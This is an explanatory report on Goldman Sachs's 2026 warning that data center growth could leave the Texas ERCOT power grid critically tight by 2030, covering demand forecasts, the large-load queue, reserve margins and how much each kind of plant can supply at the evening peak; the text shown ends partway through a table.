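# Goldman Sachs's 2026 warning about data centers and the Texas power grid

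## What Goldman said, and how the Texas grid works

In May 2026, analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that the Texas power market would probably become critically tight by 2030 unless new supply arrived faster than planned. The main reason is data centers, buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and other online services. Developers want to build so many in Texas that demand for electricity could exceed what the state's power plants can supply.

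The demand figures behind the warning come from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid that serves most of the state. ERCOT had recently released a preliminary forecast of peak demand, the highest demand on the grid in a given period, for 2026 to 2032. Excluding most new medium and large customers, it expected the summer peak to grow by 5.2% a year from 2026 to 2030, up from 3.4% a year between 2022 and 2025. Including those customers raised the forecast to 31% a year, enough to nearly triple peak demand in four years.

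Goldman's analysts could make their case with a far smaller number than the 31%. In Goldman Sachs' *Two-Sided Balance Risks From ERCOT Bullish Demand Forecasts* (2026), a note dated 11 May, they acknowledged that delays and cancellations would stop some of the projects. Large customers had asked to connect about 200 gigawatts (GW) of demand. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. If only 10% of those 200 GW ever start drawing power, demand will grow by more than 9% a year. Effective capacity, the generating capacity the grid can count on when supply is tightest, should grow by 6% a year on current schedules. Over four years, 9% growth would raise demand by about 41%, while 6% growth would raise capacity by about 26%.

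The analysts also calculated that, on ERCOT's full forecast, Texas would go from 11% of US peak summer demand in 2025 to 39% in 2030. This assumes that total US demand keeps growing at its recent pace, but if Texas grew by 31% a year, demand elsewhere would have to shrink for that to happen. Texas's share would be lower in practice, and the 10% case better reflects what Goldman thought likely.

### The note of May and the article of June

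"Two-sided" in the title refers to a second, opposite risk, that Texas ends up with more power than it needs. This would happen if regulators, grid planners and investors all acted on a very high forecast and the data centers failed to appear. Texas leads the US effort to expand supply for new demand, the analysts wrote. ERCOT is changing how it admits large customers, planning new transmission lines and improving how its real-time market dispatches power, while solar and battery capacity keeps expanding. At a public meeting, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), the state regulator that oversees ERCOT, had described forecasts like ERCOT's as the foundation of regulation, policy and grid planning.

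Goldman's analysts thought the market would very likely be critically tight in 2030 if supply stays on its current schedule. They gave no odds for the opposite outcome, and the note makes no single prediction for that year.

About a month later, around 9 or 10 June, the financial blog ZeroHedge, whose writers share the pen name Tyler Durden, published the growth figures. In *Goldman Flags Tightening Power Grid In Texas Amid Rapid Data Center Growth*, Durden (2026) repeated the comparison of 9% with 6% and the conclusion that a critically tight market was highly probable unless supply sped up. Durden also raised a separate concern, that groups of proposed data centers might all disconnect from the grid at once during a routine disturbance. Readers who saw the warning in June were therefore reading a secondhand account of a four-week-old note, which was itself a commentary on ERCOT's forecast.

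### Goldman's other statements

In November 2025 Goldman's analysts counted eight of the 13 US regional grids already at or below critical levels of spare capacity, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*. On 6 January 2026 Samantha Dart, co-head of global commodities research, told a Goldman energy conference in Miami that almost all US grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030. "We aren't adding enough capacity," she said, in remarks reported by Bloomberg Law's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026).

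Goldman's analysts were calmer about Texas in particular. In *U.S. Local Regulatory Pushbacks Against Data Centers Are Not Slowing Development*, a note that circulated in early February, Wei, Struyven and Dart (2026) estimated that the Texas market would stay softer than other key regional markets, and ranked the state among the most competitive places for new data centers. On 20 May, nine days after the warning, the bank published an article for the general public, *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (Goldman Sachs, 2026). In it, the same three analysts expected US data centers to draw 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. They saw elevated reliability risks in the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest markets, which might have to turn some data centers away. They expected only marginal tightening in Texas and Georgia, because both are adding a lot of new generation.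 That outlook ends in 2027, three years before the date in the warning.

Grid operators elsewhere in the US have also raised their forecasts. In January the operator of PJM, the Mid-Atlantic market, raised its ten-year forecast of growth in peak demand from 3.1% to 3.6% a year. In April the operator of MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, raised its twenty-year forecast from 1.6% to 2% a year, after actual growth of 0.8% in 2022–2025. Goldman's analysts cited both forecasts in the note of 11 May. Even ERCOT's lower figure of 5.2% is well above both.

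In October, another part of the bank gave a warning. Jason Tofsky, who heads digital infrastructure investment banking, called power "probably the forever bottleneck" in a report that Mills (2026) covered in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*. Tofsky's colleagues expected data center power demand worldwide to rise by 170% between 2025 and 2030, with the US accounting for more than 60% of the growth. The report is about AI infrastructure in general, and most of its evidence concerns slow grid connections and construction, so it adds little on whether Texas will run short of power.

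Goldman began factoring politics into its forecasts in November, after the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship on a promise to pause new data centers. *得州数据中心审批冻结一延再延* (2026), from the Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press (财联社), reports that Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, and his team expected short-lived moratoria in several states. They estimated that Texas alone holds about 26.7% of planned US data center capacity. Carly Davenport, who covers utilities for the bank, thought the effect in Texas would be mainly on timing and would leave the long-term opportunity intact.

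Later that month the bank forecast 52 GW of new US data center capacity in 2028, as Business Standard reported in *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). Virginia and Texas together account for 36% of it, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026). The analysts wrote that growth on that scale could tighten US power markets further, but that a policy change after the midterm elections might relieve some of the pressure.

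### Who writes this research, and for whom

Hongcen Wei, Daan Struyven and Samantha Dart work in Goldman's commodities research team, which follows markets such as gas, oil and electricity for the bank's clients. The public article of 20 May appears to draw on their client note of 5 May, *US Data Center Power Demand Likely to Surge* (2026). The note of 11 May circulates in a Korean translation that names no authors. The three analysts probably wrote the warning too, because the note belongs to a series called Power Tracker and they signed an earlier issue, *Solid US Power Demand* (2025), with two others.

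Clients use such research to decide what to buy and sell. A judgment that a market will be "tight" is primarily about prices, and Goldman is writing for people with money in gas, power or utility shares. In its client notes, Goldman tells investors to treat the research as only one factor in a decision. Davenport's *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge*, a 2024 Goldman report, includes a standard disclosure that the firm may have a conflict of interest that could affect its objectivity.

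That conflict could arise in Texas, where at the end of 2025 the bank was helping to raise money for private gas-fired power campuses that would serve data centers in south Dallas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Goldman Helps Lead Financing for 5-Gigawatt Texas AI Power Sites* (2025). A forecast of scarce power helps to sell power plants, while a forecast of plentiful power helps to sell data centers. The bank's analysts published something close to each about Texas within nine days in May, which is hard to read as a consistent sales pitch. The demand figures also come from ERCOT, so readers can check them without relying on the bank.

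### A grid of its own

ERCOT is a nonprofit that owns no power plants or transmission lines. Its staff match supply to demand from moment to moment, run the wholesale market where generators sell power, and study how new plants, lines and large customers would affect the grid. The PUCT sets ERCOT's rules within laws that the state legislature passes, and the governor appoints the PUCT's commissioners.

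As part of its job, ERCOT (2025) forecasts peak demand by combining past trends with the number of homes and businesses, the state of the economy, temperatures and the expected growth in large loads, then subtracting what rooftop solar panels will supply. It separately forecasts the peak demand that remains after wind and solar farms have contributed, because the grid is often under the most strain in the early evening, when the sun is setting and people still want air conditioning.

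Texas gets nearly all its power from its own grid, as Griessel (2026) notes in *Texas Has A Power Grid Unlike Any Other State*, mostly for legal reasons. In 1935 Congress gave federal regulators authority over wholesale power sales between states, and Texas utilities avoided it by keeping their lines inside the state. Texas politicians and power companies have since preferred to keep it that way. A few converter stations now connect the ERCOT grid to the eastern US grid and to Mexico, and together they can carry about 1.2 GW. Peak demand reached a record 91.1 GW on 22 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), so imports could cover little more than 1% of it.

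The Texas grid's isolation matters for both risks Goldman identified. Grid operators elsewhere in the country can import power from their neighbors during a shortage, if the neighbors have any to spare, but Texas has to find almost all of its spare capacity within the state. Companies that build too many plants in Texas also cannot sell much of the surplus power elsewhere.

### How prices signal a shortage

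Texas has an energy-only market. Generators earn money for the power they produce and for reserve services, such as standing ready to start at short notice, but not simply for having capacity available in future years. PJM, by contrast, holds auctions in which plant owners are paid for promising to be available in a later year.

Generators offer power at a price, and ERCOT's dispatch system generally takes the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The most expensive plant needed sets the price for everyone at that place on the grid. On an ordinary day, the price is tens of dollars per megawatt-hour. As reserves run down, market rules push the price up because each remaining megawatt of reserve is worth more when a shortfall is near. In a severe shortage, the price can climb to thousands of dollars. The PUCT lowered its price cap from $9,000 to $5,000 after a disastrous winter storm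 in 2021.

A gas plant that runs only on the hardest days may earn most of its income in a few high-priced hours. If investors expect more of these hours, they have a reason to build new plants, which then bring prices down again. Texas does not require power companies to keep a fixed surplus, so the surplus depends on how much investors decide to finance based on their guesses about future prices. A tight market is therefore part of how the system is meant to correct itself, and Goldman's condition about a faster supply response depends on whether those investors act in time.

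The market may not deliver enough new power plants in time. Goldman's analysts say a data center usually takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits. Power plants often take longer, and investors must commit money years before they know whether the promised customers exist. In August 2026, according to Utility Dive, the consultancy Ascend Analytics argued that the energy-only market no longer offers enough certainty of revenue to finance the dispatchable plants Texas needs, which operators can turn up on demand. Ascend also found that gas turbines are scarce and that prices for future delivery keep diverging from what the market later pays, which makes those prices a less reliable guide for investors. Fear of an oversupplied market, one of the two risks in Goldman's note, gives investors a good reason to wait, but waiting makes the other risk, a tight market, more likely.

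### Large loads, and why they come to Texas

Engineers call a customer's demand a load. Under the connection rules that the PUCT drew up in 2026, a large load is a single site that draws 75 MW or more. The engineering firm CES traces that threshold to Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law. Many data centers draw much more. A 100 MW site uses as much electricity in a year as 350,000 to 400,000 electric cars, according to an International Energy Agency comparison cited by The Texas Tribune (2025). Factories, oil and gas operations and cryptocurrency mines can also be large loads, but data centers make up most of the requests to connect.

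The Tribune attributes the rush to Texas to relatively cheap energy, easy connection to the grid, and friendly taxes and regulation. The *Data Center White Paper* from the University of Texas's Bureau of Economic Geology adds ample land, energy resources and a good fiber-optic network. But Wei and colleagues wrote in their February note that power costs are not a primary driver of data center expansion. They argued that developers want power that is available soon and that the grid operator is unlikely to cut off, and they thought Texas did well on both. In 2025 the state ranked second to Virginia in both data center capacity and new additions.

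If they are right about the motive, high prices alone will not drive many data centers away, and Texas attracts them with a power surplus that new data centers use up. Texas could also have enough power for the state as a whole and still be unable to deliver it to a particular site. Researchers at the University of Houston expect much of the growth in rural West and Northwest Texas and around Dallas and Houston. The rural areas are close to wind, sun and gas but lack transmission lines, while the two cities lack both transmission lines and generation.

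### A tight market and a blackout

The usual measure of a grid's tightness is the reserve margin, which is effective capacity minus peak demand, divided by peak demand. An imaginary grid with 115 GW of effective capacity and a peak of 100 GW has 15 GW to spare, a reserve margin of 15%. If demand then grows by 9% in a year and capacity by 6%, as in Goldman's example, the peak rises to 109 GW and capacity to 121.9 GW, and the margin falls to about 12%. After a second such year the margin is below 9%, so the grid is less secure than when it started, even though it has gained 14 GW of capacity.

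Grid operators typically aim for a margin of at least 15%, according to Carrier Management's report on Dart's January talk. Goldman's analysts call a market "critically tight" when its margin is below that level.

A market can fall below that line without anyone losing power. But a thin margin means there are more hours in the year when a heat wave, a still evening and a broken power plant could together cause a shortage. When supply gets tight, prices jump first. ERCOT can then call on its reserves, ask the public to save electricity, and cut the use of customers who have agreed to it in advance. It orders utilities to disconnect homes and businesses in rotation only if those measures fall short. ERCOT appealed for conservation 11 times in 2023 and not at all in the summer of 2024, according to the Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank. ERCOT ordered no rotating outages in either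 summer.

Blackouts can also happen when planners forecast more than enough capacity. ERCOT's planners expected to have capacity to spare in the winter of 2020–21. In February 2021 a storm froze power plants and the gas wells and pipelines that supplied them. Too many existing plants were unable to run, so ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect as much as 20 GW of demand to save the grid from collapse. Millions of Texans lost heat and light, many for days.

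## Forecasting demand from data centers that may never be built

Forecasters can predict with some confidence how many homes and shops Texas will have in 2030. Data center demand is harder to predict because one company's decision can add or remove as much demand as a city. ERCOT therefore builds its long-term forecast in two layers. The first is baseline demand, which excludes most new medium and large loads. The second is the projects that developers have taken to their local utilities. Most of the disagreement about Texas's demand in 2030 concerns the second layer.

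### The baseline

In April 2026 ERCOT forecast a baseline peak of 98,087 MW for 2026, rising to 111,318 MW in 2032. *CEO Update*, a set of slides for the board by ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas (2026), listed the baseline's components as economic growth, electric vehicles, rooftop solar panels, growth at existing cryptocurrency mines, and large loads already running.

The economic part of the forecast comes from regression models, which are formulas fitted to past demand. According to ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025), which covers the previous year's forecast, forecasters start with Moody's county-level figures on jobs, housing and population, and also account for the weather and the day of the week.

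The baseline depends partly on customer behavior. Many large customers cut their use during the few summer hours that determine their share of transmission costs. If they stopped, the peak would be 3.1 to 3.3 GW higher, according to *Supply Analysis Working Group (SAWG) July 2026 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026), which summarizes ERCOT's July revision. In that revision, ERCOT also lowered its estimate of rooftop solar's contribution because it expects homeowners to install panels more slowly and the panels to produce less.

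ERCOT's April baseline grows by about 2.3% a year from 2026 to 2030, less than half the 5.2% that Goldman's analysts took from the same forecast. The two rates are consistent if Goldman counted from the actual 2025 peak of about 83 GW. From that peak, five years of growth at 5.2% a year reaches ERCOT's baseline for 2030, and five years at 31% reaches its total with the new large and medium loads. Goldman's rates therefore seem to cover five years of growth rather than four. The extra year makes a difference, because at 9% a year demand rises by 41% in four years and 54% in five.

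About 15 GW of the 24 GW of baseline growth to 2030 comes in one jump, between the 2025 peak and the forecast for 2026. Demand in 2026 peaked at about 91 GW, so even the baseline, which nobody disputes, started some 7 GW too high.

### What the utilities reported

Texas planners used to count a large new customer only after it signed an agreement. A 2023 state law, House Bill 5066, required them to include customers who were still seeking a connection and had not signed. The argument for this is that a transmission line often takes longer to build than a data center, so planners who wait for signatures will finish the line late. But including unsigned customers makes the forecast much less certain. Energy Central's *ERCOT says Texas demand could quadruple but cautions forecast may be inflated* describes the requirement as covering every medium and large project in a utility's pipeline, even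 one that a developer has only discussed with the utility.

For the 2026 forecast, the PUCT added a filter. In a notice of 11 February, ERCOT (2026) asked utilities to list future loads by 1 April. For each load of 75 MW or more, the utility had to supply a notarized statement that the project met conditions in ERCOT's planning rules. Medium loads, from 25 MW up to 75 MW, needed no such statement. The filter cut the large loads that utilities reported for 2032 to 243 GW, a little over half of what developers had requested by then. That was still enough to more than triple the baseline.

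| Year | Baseline (MW) | Large loads reported by utilities (MW) | Total with large and medium loads (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 98,087 | 11,443 | 112,371 |
| 2027 | 100,855 | 45,531 | 152,882 |
| 2028 | 102,420 | 108,416 | 221,379 |
| 2029 | 105,383 | 160,660 | 278,003 |
| 2030 | 107,287 | 199,542 | 319,650 |
| 2031 | 108,023 | 225,466 | 346,715 |
| 2032 | 111,318 | 242,999 | 367,790 |

Data centers, not counting cryptocurrency mines, make up 94% of the large loads in 2032. Factories, oil and gas sites and crypto mines together account for less than 15 GW, and medium loads add about 13 GW.

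Forecasts for the early years are the easiest to check. Utilities reported 45.5 GW of new large loads by 2027. In August 2026 ERCOT (2026) told the PUCT that 17 data centers and crypto mines had finished every step except the final approval to switch on. Their combined demand would rise to 6.6 GW over five years. Another 23 large loads, with 8.8 GW, were candidates to start in the first half of 2027. A further 3.2 GW had approval in April but was not yet running. These loads total less than 19 GW by mid-2027, well under half of what the utilities reported for the year, and many of the sites will start small.

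The day ERCOT released the total, it wrote in its announcement that the forecast "is not a prediction of what will be built". Vegas said he believed the forecast was higher than future growth would be, according to Texas Scorecard. ERCOT also told the PUCT's commissioners that it had concerns about using the figures to plan transmission lines or judge whether Texas would have enough power. It published the figures anyway because its rules prescribed the method.

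### Why developers ask for more than they build

Grid capacity at any one site is limited, so developers want to apply early, and an application costs little compared with the value of a site that can get power. A company that wants one 500 MW campus can approach several utilities. Rival developers can also apply for separate sites, hoping to win the same tenant. Each application adds 500 MW to the total requested, although at most one of the sites will draw the power.

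The published totals do not separate duplicates from distinct projects, so outsiders can only guess how common duplicates are. ERCOT now requires many applicants to disclose substantially similar requests. AEP Texas, a large utility, also asks its customers about overlapping projects, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

Other requests are real but speculative. A developer may have an option on land and have talked to a utility, but have no tenant, financing or engineering. In its monthly report for April, ERCOT (2026) divided the 445.8 GW of requests by stage. Nobody had yet submitted studies to ERCOT for 321 GW, nearly three quarters of the total. ERCOT was reviewing 93.7 GW, and 22 GW had met the main requirements for connection. Only 5.9 GW was running. Even that figure overstates how much those sites add to peak demand, because ERCOT adds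 up the highest demand each site has ever reached, regardless of when.

Projects with land, money and a tenant can still run late. For a project that is not yet switched on to count among the most advanced, its developer must generally attest that it has ordered the equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive and has binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor. ERCOT asks for these because a site without transformers, or without crews to install them, will miss its date even if its owner is serious. Data Center Frontier reports that AEP Texas had contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030, and the utility noted that the timing depends on the availability of resources.

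Politics can also delay projects. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to verify and audit data center projects before letting them proceed, and ERCOT stopped giving large data centers and crypto mines approval to switch on. This delayed 17 sites that needed only that approval.

Each reason affects a forecast differently. A duplicate adds no demand. A speculative site may find a tenant and go ahead, or it may be dropped. A late project shifts demand from 2030 to 2031 or 2032, so a forecaster who treats every missed date as a cancellation will underestimate demand in those later years.

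### Totals that are easy to confuse

The large-load queue lists all requests to connect, whether or not anyone will build the projects. It grew from just under 72 GW to more than 200 GW over the 11 months to October 2025, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*, an article for the Texas reliability monitor. (The article gives the year as 2026, which must be a mistake, since the queue was more than twice as large by then.) In November 2025 the queue stood at 226 GW.

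By the following spring the total had nearly doubled. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, slides for a state senate committee, put it at about 410 GW on 1 April. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) recorded a slight fall in early March after some developers canceled, and slides by ERCOT (2026) show another, from 445.8 GW in the April report to about 438 GW on 21 May. In June the total reached 474 GW, about 90% of it data centers.

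Goldman's 200 GW almost exactly matches the 199,542 MW of large loads that utilities reported for 2030. The June article, as reposted on Prophecy Update (2026), presented the figure as a queue of applications, but the queue was more than twice that size when Goldman published its note. The arithmetic also fits, since adding 10% of 200 GW to the 2030 baseline gives a peak of about 127 GW, or 9% annual growth from 2025. Adding 10% of the May queue would have given about 151 GW. Goldman's 10% case therefore amounts to less than 5% of the May queue.

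Several other ERCOT figures also lie close to 200 GW:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 200 GW | Large loads that utilities reported in April 2026 for the year 2030 |
| More than 200 GW | The whole queue in October 2025 |
| About 205 GW | Requests that qualified in July 2026 for ERCOT's first joint study |
| About 209 GW | Total demand in 2030, apparently from ERCOT's 2025 forecast |

Energy-Storage.news' *ERCOT’s projected load growth ‘unrealistic and impossible’, Ascend Analytics says* compares the 209 GW forecast for 2030 with the consultancy's own forecast of 119 GW. The 209 GW cannot come from the April 2026 forecast, which totals 319.65 GW for 2030. Argus Media reports a much lower figure for that year, 138 GW, which also seems to date from 2025. The two figures probably differ because ERCOT had by then used historical data to discount the utilities' numbers, as RTO Insider's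 *ERCOT* (2025) describes. If so, the undiscounted forecast for 2030 rose by more than 110 GW in a year. Texas did not become that much more attractive in 12 months, so much of the increase must come from changes in what developers asked for and what utilities passed on.

### Three ways to discount the requests

A realization rate is the share of planned demand that is connected and running by its planned date. Goldman's analysts estimate it from the track record of data center projects, where 72% of those due within four quarters were on time. In their forecasts, they assume a rate of about 60% for projects due in one year and 50% for those due in two.

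The gap between these rates and the 10% that the same analysts applied to Texas probably reflects how far along the projects are. A project due to open within a year or two usually has a site, a permit and builders at work, while many on the utilities' list for 2030 have none of these. Half of the 199.5 GW on that list would be about 100 GW, more than the record peak demand on the ERCOT grid. The 10% looks more like a deliberately low test case, which Goldman used to show how little needs to be built for the market to tighten.

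Goldman's rates are most useful for the next two years and of little use for 2030. They measure whether projects open on time, so a project that opens six months late counts as a miss even though its demand will arrive. A data center can also open on time but use only part of the power requested for it.

ERCOT considered a realization rate of its own. Its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), a notice of 18 May about a filing in PUCT Project 59772, describes two options. Under one, ERCOT would look at the data centers and similar computing loads that utilities had reported in 2025 as due to switch on by 1 March 2026. It would calculate the share that had switched on by that date and discount the new forecast accordingly. The notice does not give the rate.

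This option has the advantage of using Texas projects reported through the same channel as the forecast, but it rests on one group of projects over about a year. Utilities reported that group before the PUCT required notarized statements, so the next group might do better. However, projects due in 2026 were probably further along than those now due in 2032, so the same rate could be far too high for later years. A single percentage would also cut the forecast equally in every part of the state, which would do little to help engineers decide where to put a transmission line.

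The other option was to count projects according to Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of many large-load requests. ERCOT sorts the requests by how advanced they are. The most advanced, called Base Load (a label unrelated to baseline demand), keep their full allocation without a new study. ERCOT recommended this option because Batch Zero will produce a transmission plan that utilities can act on, and because industry had examined its criteria more closely than those behind the April forecast.

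On 18 June the PUCT agreed and told ERCOT to use the Base Load number. The commissioners argued that this would base planning on actual numbers, according to ERCOT's June monthly report (2026). The report added that few in the industry had considered the 368 GW total credible. The decision delayed the forecast because ERCOT had to classify the projects before it could know the Base Load total. ERCOT also skipped its May report on capacity and demand.

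Counting Base Load relies on a rule about paperwork instead of estimated probabilities, and it can overstate or understate demand. It includes 100% of the demand that a qualifying developer requested, even if the building opens two years late or half empty. Projects that ERCOT still has to study count as zero, although ERCOT may allocate power to many of them between 2028 and 2032. Data centers that developers propose after the July 2026 deadlines also count as zero, although six years is ample time to build one. Batch Zero also leaves out medium loads. In April ERCOT knew of 157 medium data centers and crypto mines, which had requested about 8.8 GW.

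The errors partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly. For 2028, the Base Load count is more likely to be too high, because delays have the larger effect and few latecomers can open in time. By 2032, the projects it omits matter much more. ERCOT seems aware of the problem. Hanson and colleagues report a proposal for ERCOT's reliability assessments to include high and low cases for the projects under study.

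### The July figure of 175 GW

On 29 July, Vegas told a state senate committee that demand would reach roughly 175 GW by 2032, The Texas Tribune reported. That is less than half the April total but nearly twice the record peak.

Vegas's slides for the same hearing, *ERCOT Update*, show where the figure probably comes from. As of 28 July, they listed 498 GW of demand. Of that, 150 projects with 65 GW were eligible as Base Load. Another 25 GW was eligible for Batch Zero, but ERCOT had not decided whether to treat it as Base Load. A further 114 GW would need study. Projects totaling 20 GW had dropped out because their developers did not submit a computer model of how the site would behave during a disturbance, and the remaining 274 GW had no qualifying study.

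The April baseline for 2032 is 111.3 GW. Adding 65 GW of Base Load gives 176.3 GW, within 1% of Vegas's number. ERCOT revised the baseline in July, which could easily account for the small difference. *Texas power demand could double with data center surge* (Webb, 2026) also reports that at least 65 GW of the growth would come from large projects, almost all of them data centers.

If that is how ERCOT got to 175 GW, the figure includes no allowance for delay or cancellation among the Base Load projects. If only half of the 65 GW were running by 2032, the peak would be about 144 GW. If ERCOT instead moved all of the undecided 25 GW into Base Load and everything opened, the peak would be about 201 GW. The 175 GW figure may also count some loads twice, because the baseline includes large loads that are already running, and such loads can also qualify for Batch Zero. They totaled 5.9 GW in April,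 so the correction would be a few percent at most.

Goldman's 10% case looks modest against the July figures. It requires about 20 GW of new large loads by 2030, less than a third of the Base Load in July and about half of what AEP Texas alone had under contract. Demand could still grow 9% a year if developers missed most of their dates. To dismiss the warning, a skeptic who rejects the 368 GW forecast therefore also has to argue that even the most advanced projects will mostly fail or arrive after 2030.

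### Waiting for the adjusted forecast

ERCOT had expected to know the adjusted forecast by mid-August, but Abbott's order disrupted that schedule. ERCOT postponed the final classification of projects and said the forecast should wait for it, because verified figures would be more accurate than any alternative. On 3 September it issued conditional classifications, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). Developers had three business days to dispute theirs.

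ERCOT then began asking utilities for evidence that projects met the criteria, and planned to inspect some of the sites due to open soonest. It will disqualify any project that fails verification or whose developer does not respond, which could lower the Base Load total. The total could also rise, because ERCOT was considering exceptions for 11 requests that had missed deadlines to provide financial security or submit a form. It planned to file its verification report on 10 December, before a PUCT meeting on 17 December.

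The delay holds up other work. Hobbs (2026) wrote in *System Planning and Weatherization Update* that ERCOT would use the adjusted forecast in its December report on capacity and demand, alongside scenarios in which large loads cut their use under state law. ERCOT warned in August that this report might be late too. Investors in power plants are also waiting for the forecast. Walt Baum, the head of a gas generators' trade association, told the senators that a better forecast would spur new plants "because we're going to know these projects are real", the Tribune reported.

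In the meantime, ERCOT's planners are using substitute forecasts. For a national reliability assessment, they submitted the new baseline plus the large loads from the 2025 adjusted forecast. For a long-term transmission study, they used what Blanco (2026), in *2026 Long-Term System Assessment (LTSA) Update*, calls the "ERCOT Adjusted Forecast". It probably also uses the 2025 discounting, since the study's plan for new power plants dates from December 2025. It projects peak demand of 168.9 GW in 2036 and 176.6 GW in 2041. Three weeks earlier, Vegas had given the senate committee almost the same number for 2032.

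## Counting the power available at the hardest hour

The power plants and batteries on the ERCOT grid in August 2026 had a combined capacity of about 193 GW, more than twice the record peak demand. ERCOT expected just under 93 GW to be available from 9 to 10 p.m., the hardest hour of that month's peak day. Both figures come from ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2026), which estimates two months ahead whether supply will cover demand. Most of the 100 GW difference is solar, wind and battery capacity that is unavailable at that hour because there is no sunlight, too little wind or too little charge.

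### Why the hardest hour comes after sunset

Texans use the most power in the late afternoon, when air conditioners run hardest and solar panels are still producing. Net demand is the part that other plants and batteries must supply after wind and solar farms have contributed. Its highest level, called net peak demand, comes later in the day.

In December 2025, ERCOT forecast that demand in summer 2026 would be 94.2 GW in the hour ending at 5 p.m. and 81.4 GW in the hour ending at 9 p.m., when net demand is highest (slides by Warnken and Olson, 2026, *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments*). If solar farms supply 30 GW and wind farms 10 GW at 5 p.m., other sources have to supply about 54 GW. By 9 p.m. the solar output is gone. Even if wind output has risen to 15 GW, other sources have to supply about 66 GW, although total demand has fallen by 13 GW.

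Batteries cover part of this need, but they run down during the evening, and data centers are extending the hours of high demand. ERCOT's outlook for July put the greatest risk between 8 and 9 p.m., with less than a 1% chance of an energy emergency. After ERCOT updated its demand forecast, its outlook for August put the greatest risk between 9 and 10 p.m., with a 6% chance of an emergency and a 3% chance of rotating outages on the month's peak day. ERCOT attributed the shift to new large loads, which keep demand high late into the evening and leave less charge in the batteries. It still classed the risk as low, as it does for any probability up to 10%.

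The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more risk in September because the sun sets earlier than in August and evening winds are weaker, according to Utility Dive's *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (2026).

### What each kind of plant contributes

The table compares installed capacity in August with what ERCOT expected to be available from 9 to 10 p.m. The last column gives the equivalent share for the riskiest hour of the previous winter, 7 to 8 a.m. in February, from ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2025).

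| Type | Installed, August 2026 (MW) | Available 9–10 p.m. (MW) | Share available | Share available, February morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 38,992 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Wind | 40,584 | 15,555 | 38% | 40% |
| Batteries | 20,319 | 4,619 | 23% | 38% |
| Gas | 69,724 | 53,114 | 76% | 86% |
| Coal | 13,705 | 12,663 | 92% | 93% |
| Nuclear | 5,268 | 4,973 | 94% | 98% |

Solar supplied about a third of the power at the record peak on 22 July, Utility Dive reported, but that peak came at around 5 p.m. The wind figure is a median, so wind farms will produce less than that on half of all such evenings. On the least windy 5% of evenings in ERCOT's simulations, they produce under 6 GW, almost 10 GW below the median. ERCOT considers such low wind the greatest risk for August.

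Gas plants lose some output in hot weather. Some also sit at factories that use much of their power, and a few can switch to a neighboring grid or are in long-term storage. Most of the gap for coal probably comes from one plant, Sandy Creek, whose 933 MW are out of service for an extended period.

These shares don't account for ordinary breakdowns and maintenance. ERCOT deducts another 6 GW for those at gas, coal and nuclear plants, which leaves 86,148 MW, only 147 MW more than the typical demand of 86,001 MW. It could call on a further 4,235 MW before declaring an emergency, partly from cryptocurrency mines that it expected to shut down. ERCOT still reported a reserve margin of 16.1% for the same hour, because its formula counts plants' capacity before deducting breakdowns and subtracts emergency resources from demand.

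The allowance for breakdowns may also be low. Texas RE, the state's reliability monitor, reported that outages at these plants ranged from 8.5 GW to 19.7 GW in summer 2025, although its count may include plants that ERCOT leaves out.

### Measuring the value of a new plant

Planners judge a new plant by how much more demand it would let the grid safely carry, because a single hour's output is not enough to judge it by. They call this amount the plant's effective load carrying capability, and ERCOT uses it to estimate the effective capacity of wind, solar and batteries.

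Carden, Dombrowsky and Nathan (2025) calculated the effective capacity of wind, solar and storage in ERCOT in *Effective Load Carrying Capability Study*. They simulated the 2026 grid under many combinations of weather and breakdowns, and adjusted the model until shortages occurred on one day in ten years. They then varied the amount of wind, solar and storage, and measured how much demand or other capacity had to change to bring the risk back to that level. If adding 1,000 MW of solar lets the grid carry 70 MW more demand at the same risk, the solar has an effective capacity of 70 MW, or 7%.

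How much a new solar farm helps at the riskiest hour depends on what is already on the grid. The first solar farms reduced demand on other plants during hot afternoons, which used to be the riskiest time. They reduced it so much that the riskiest time moved to after sunset, when another solar farm hardly helps. Between 2010 and 2024, ERCOT's planning reports credited solar with 74% to 100% of its capacity. Carden and colleagues found a value of 5.5% to 7.3% for a new solar farm on a summer evening. The value is slightly above zero because some of the hours measured are before dark.

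A new wind farm gets 8% to 18%, depending on its location, well below the 38% in the table. The 38% is for the whole fleet on a typical night, but shortages tend to come on still nights, when a new wind farm would probably be idle along with the old ones.

How much a battery counts depends most on how long it can run at full power. On a summer evening, a new one-hour battery counts for 14% of its capacity, a two-hour battery for 27%, a four-hour battery for 55% and a five-hour battery for 68%.

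The calculation below applies these shares to 10,000 MW of new plants, in roughly the proportions developers have asked to connect. The 90% for gas is an assumption. A new plant avoids most of the problems that lower the figure for existing plants, but still loses some output to heat and breakdowns.

| New plants | Installed (MW) | Share counted | Effective capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour batteries | 3,700 | 27% | 999 |
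| Solar | 3,500 | 7% | 245 |
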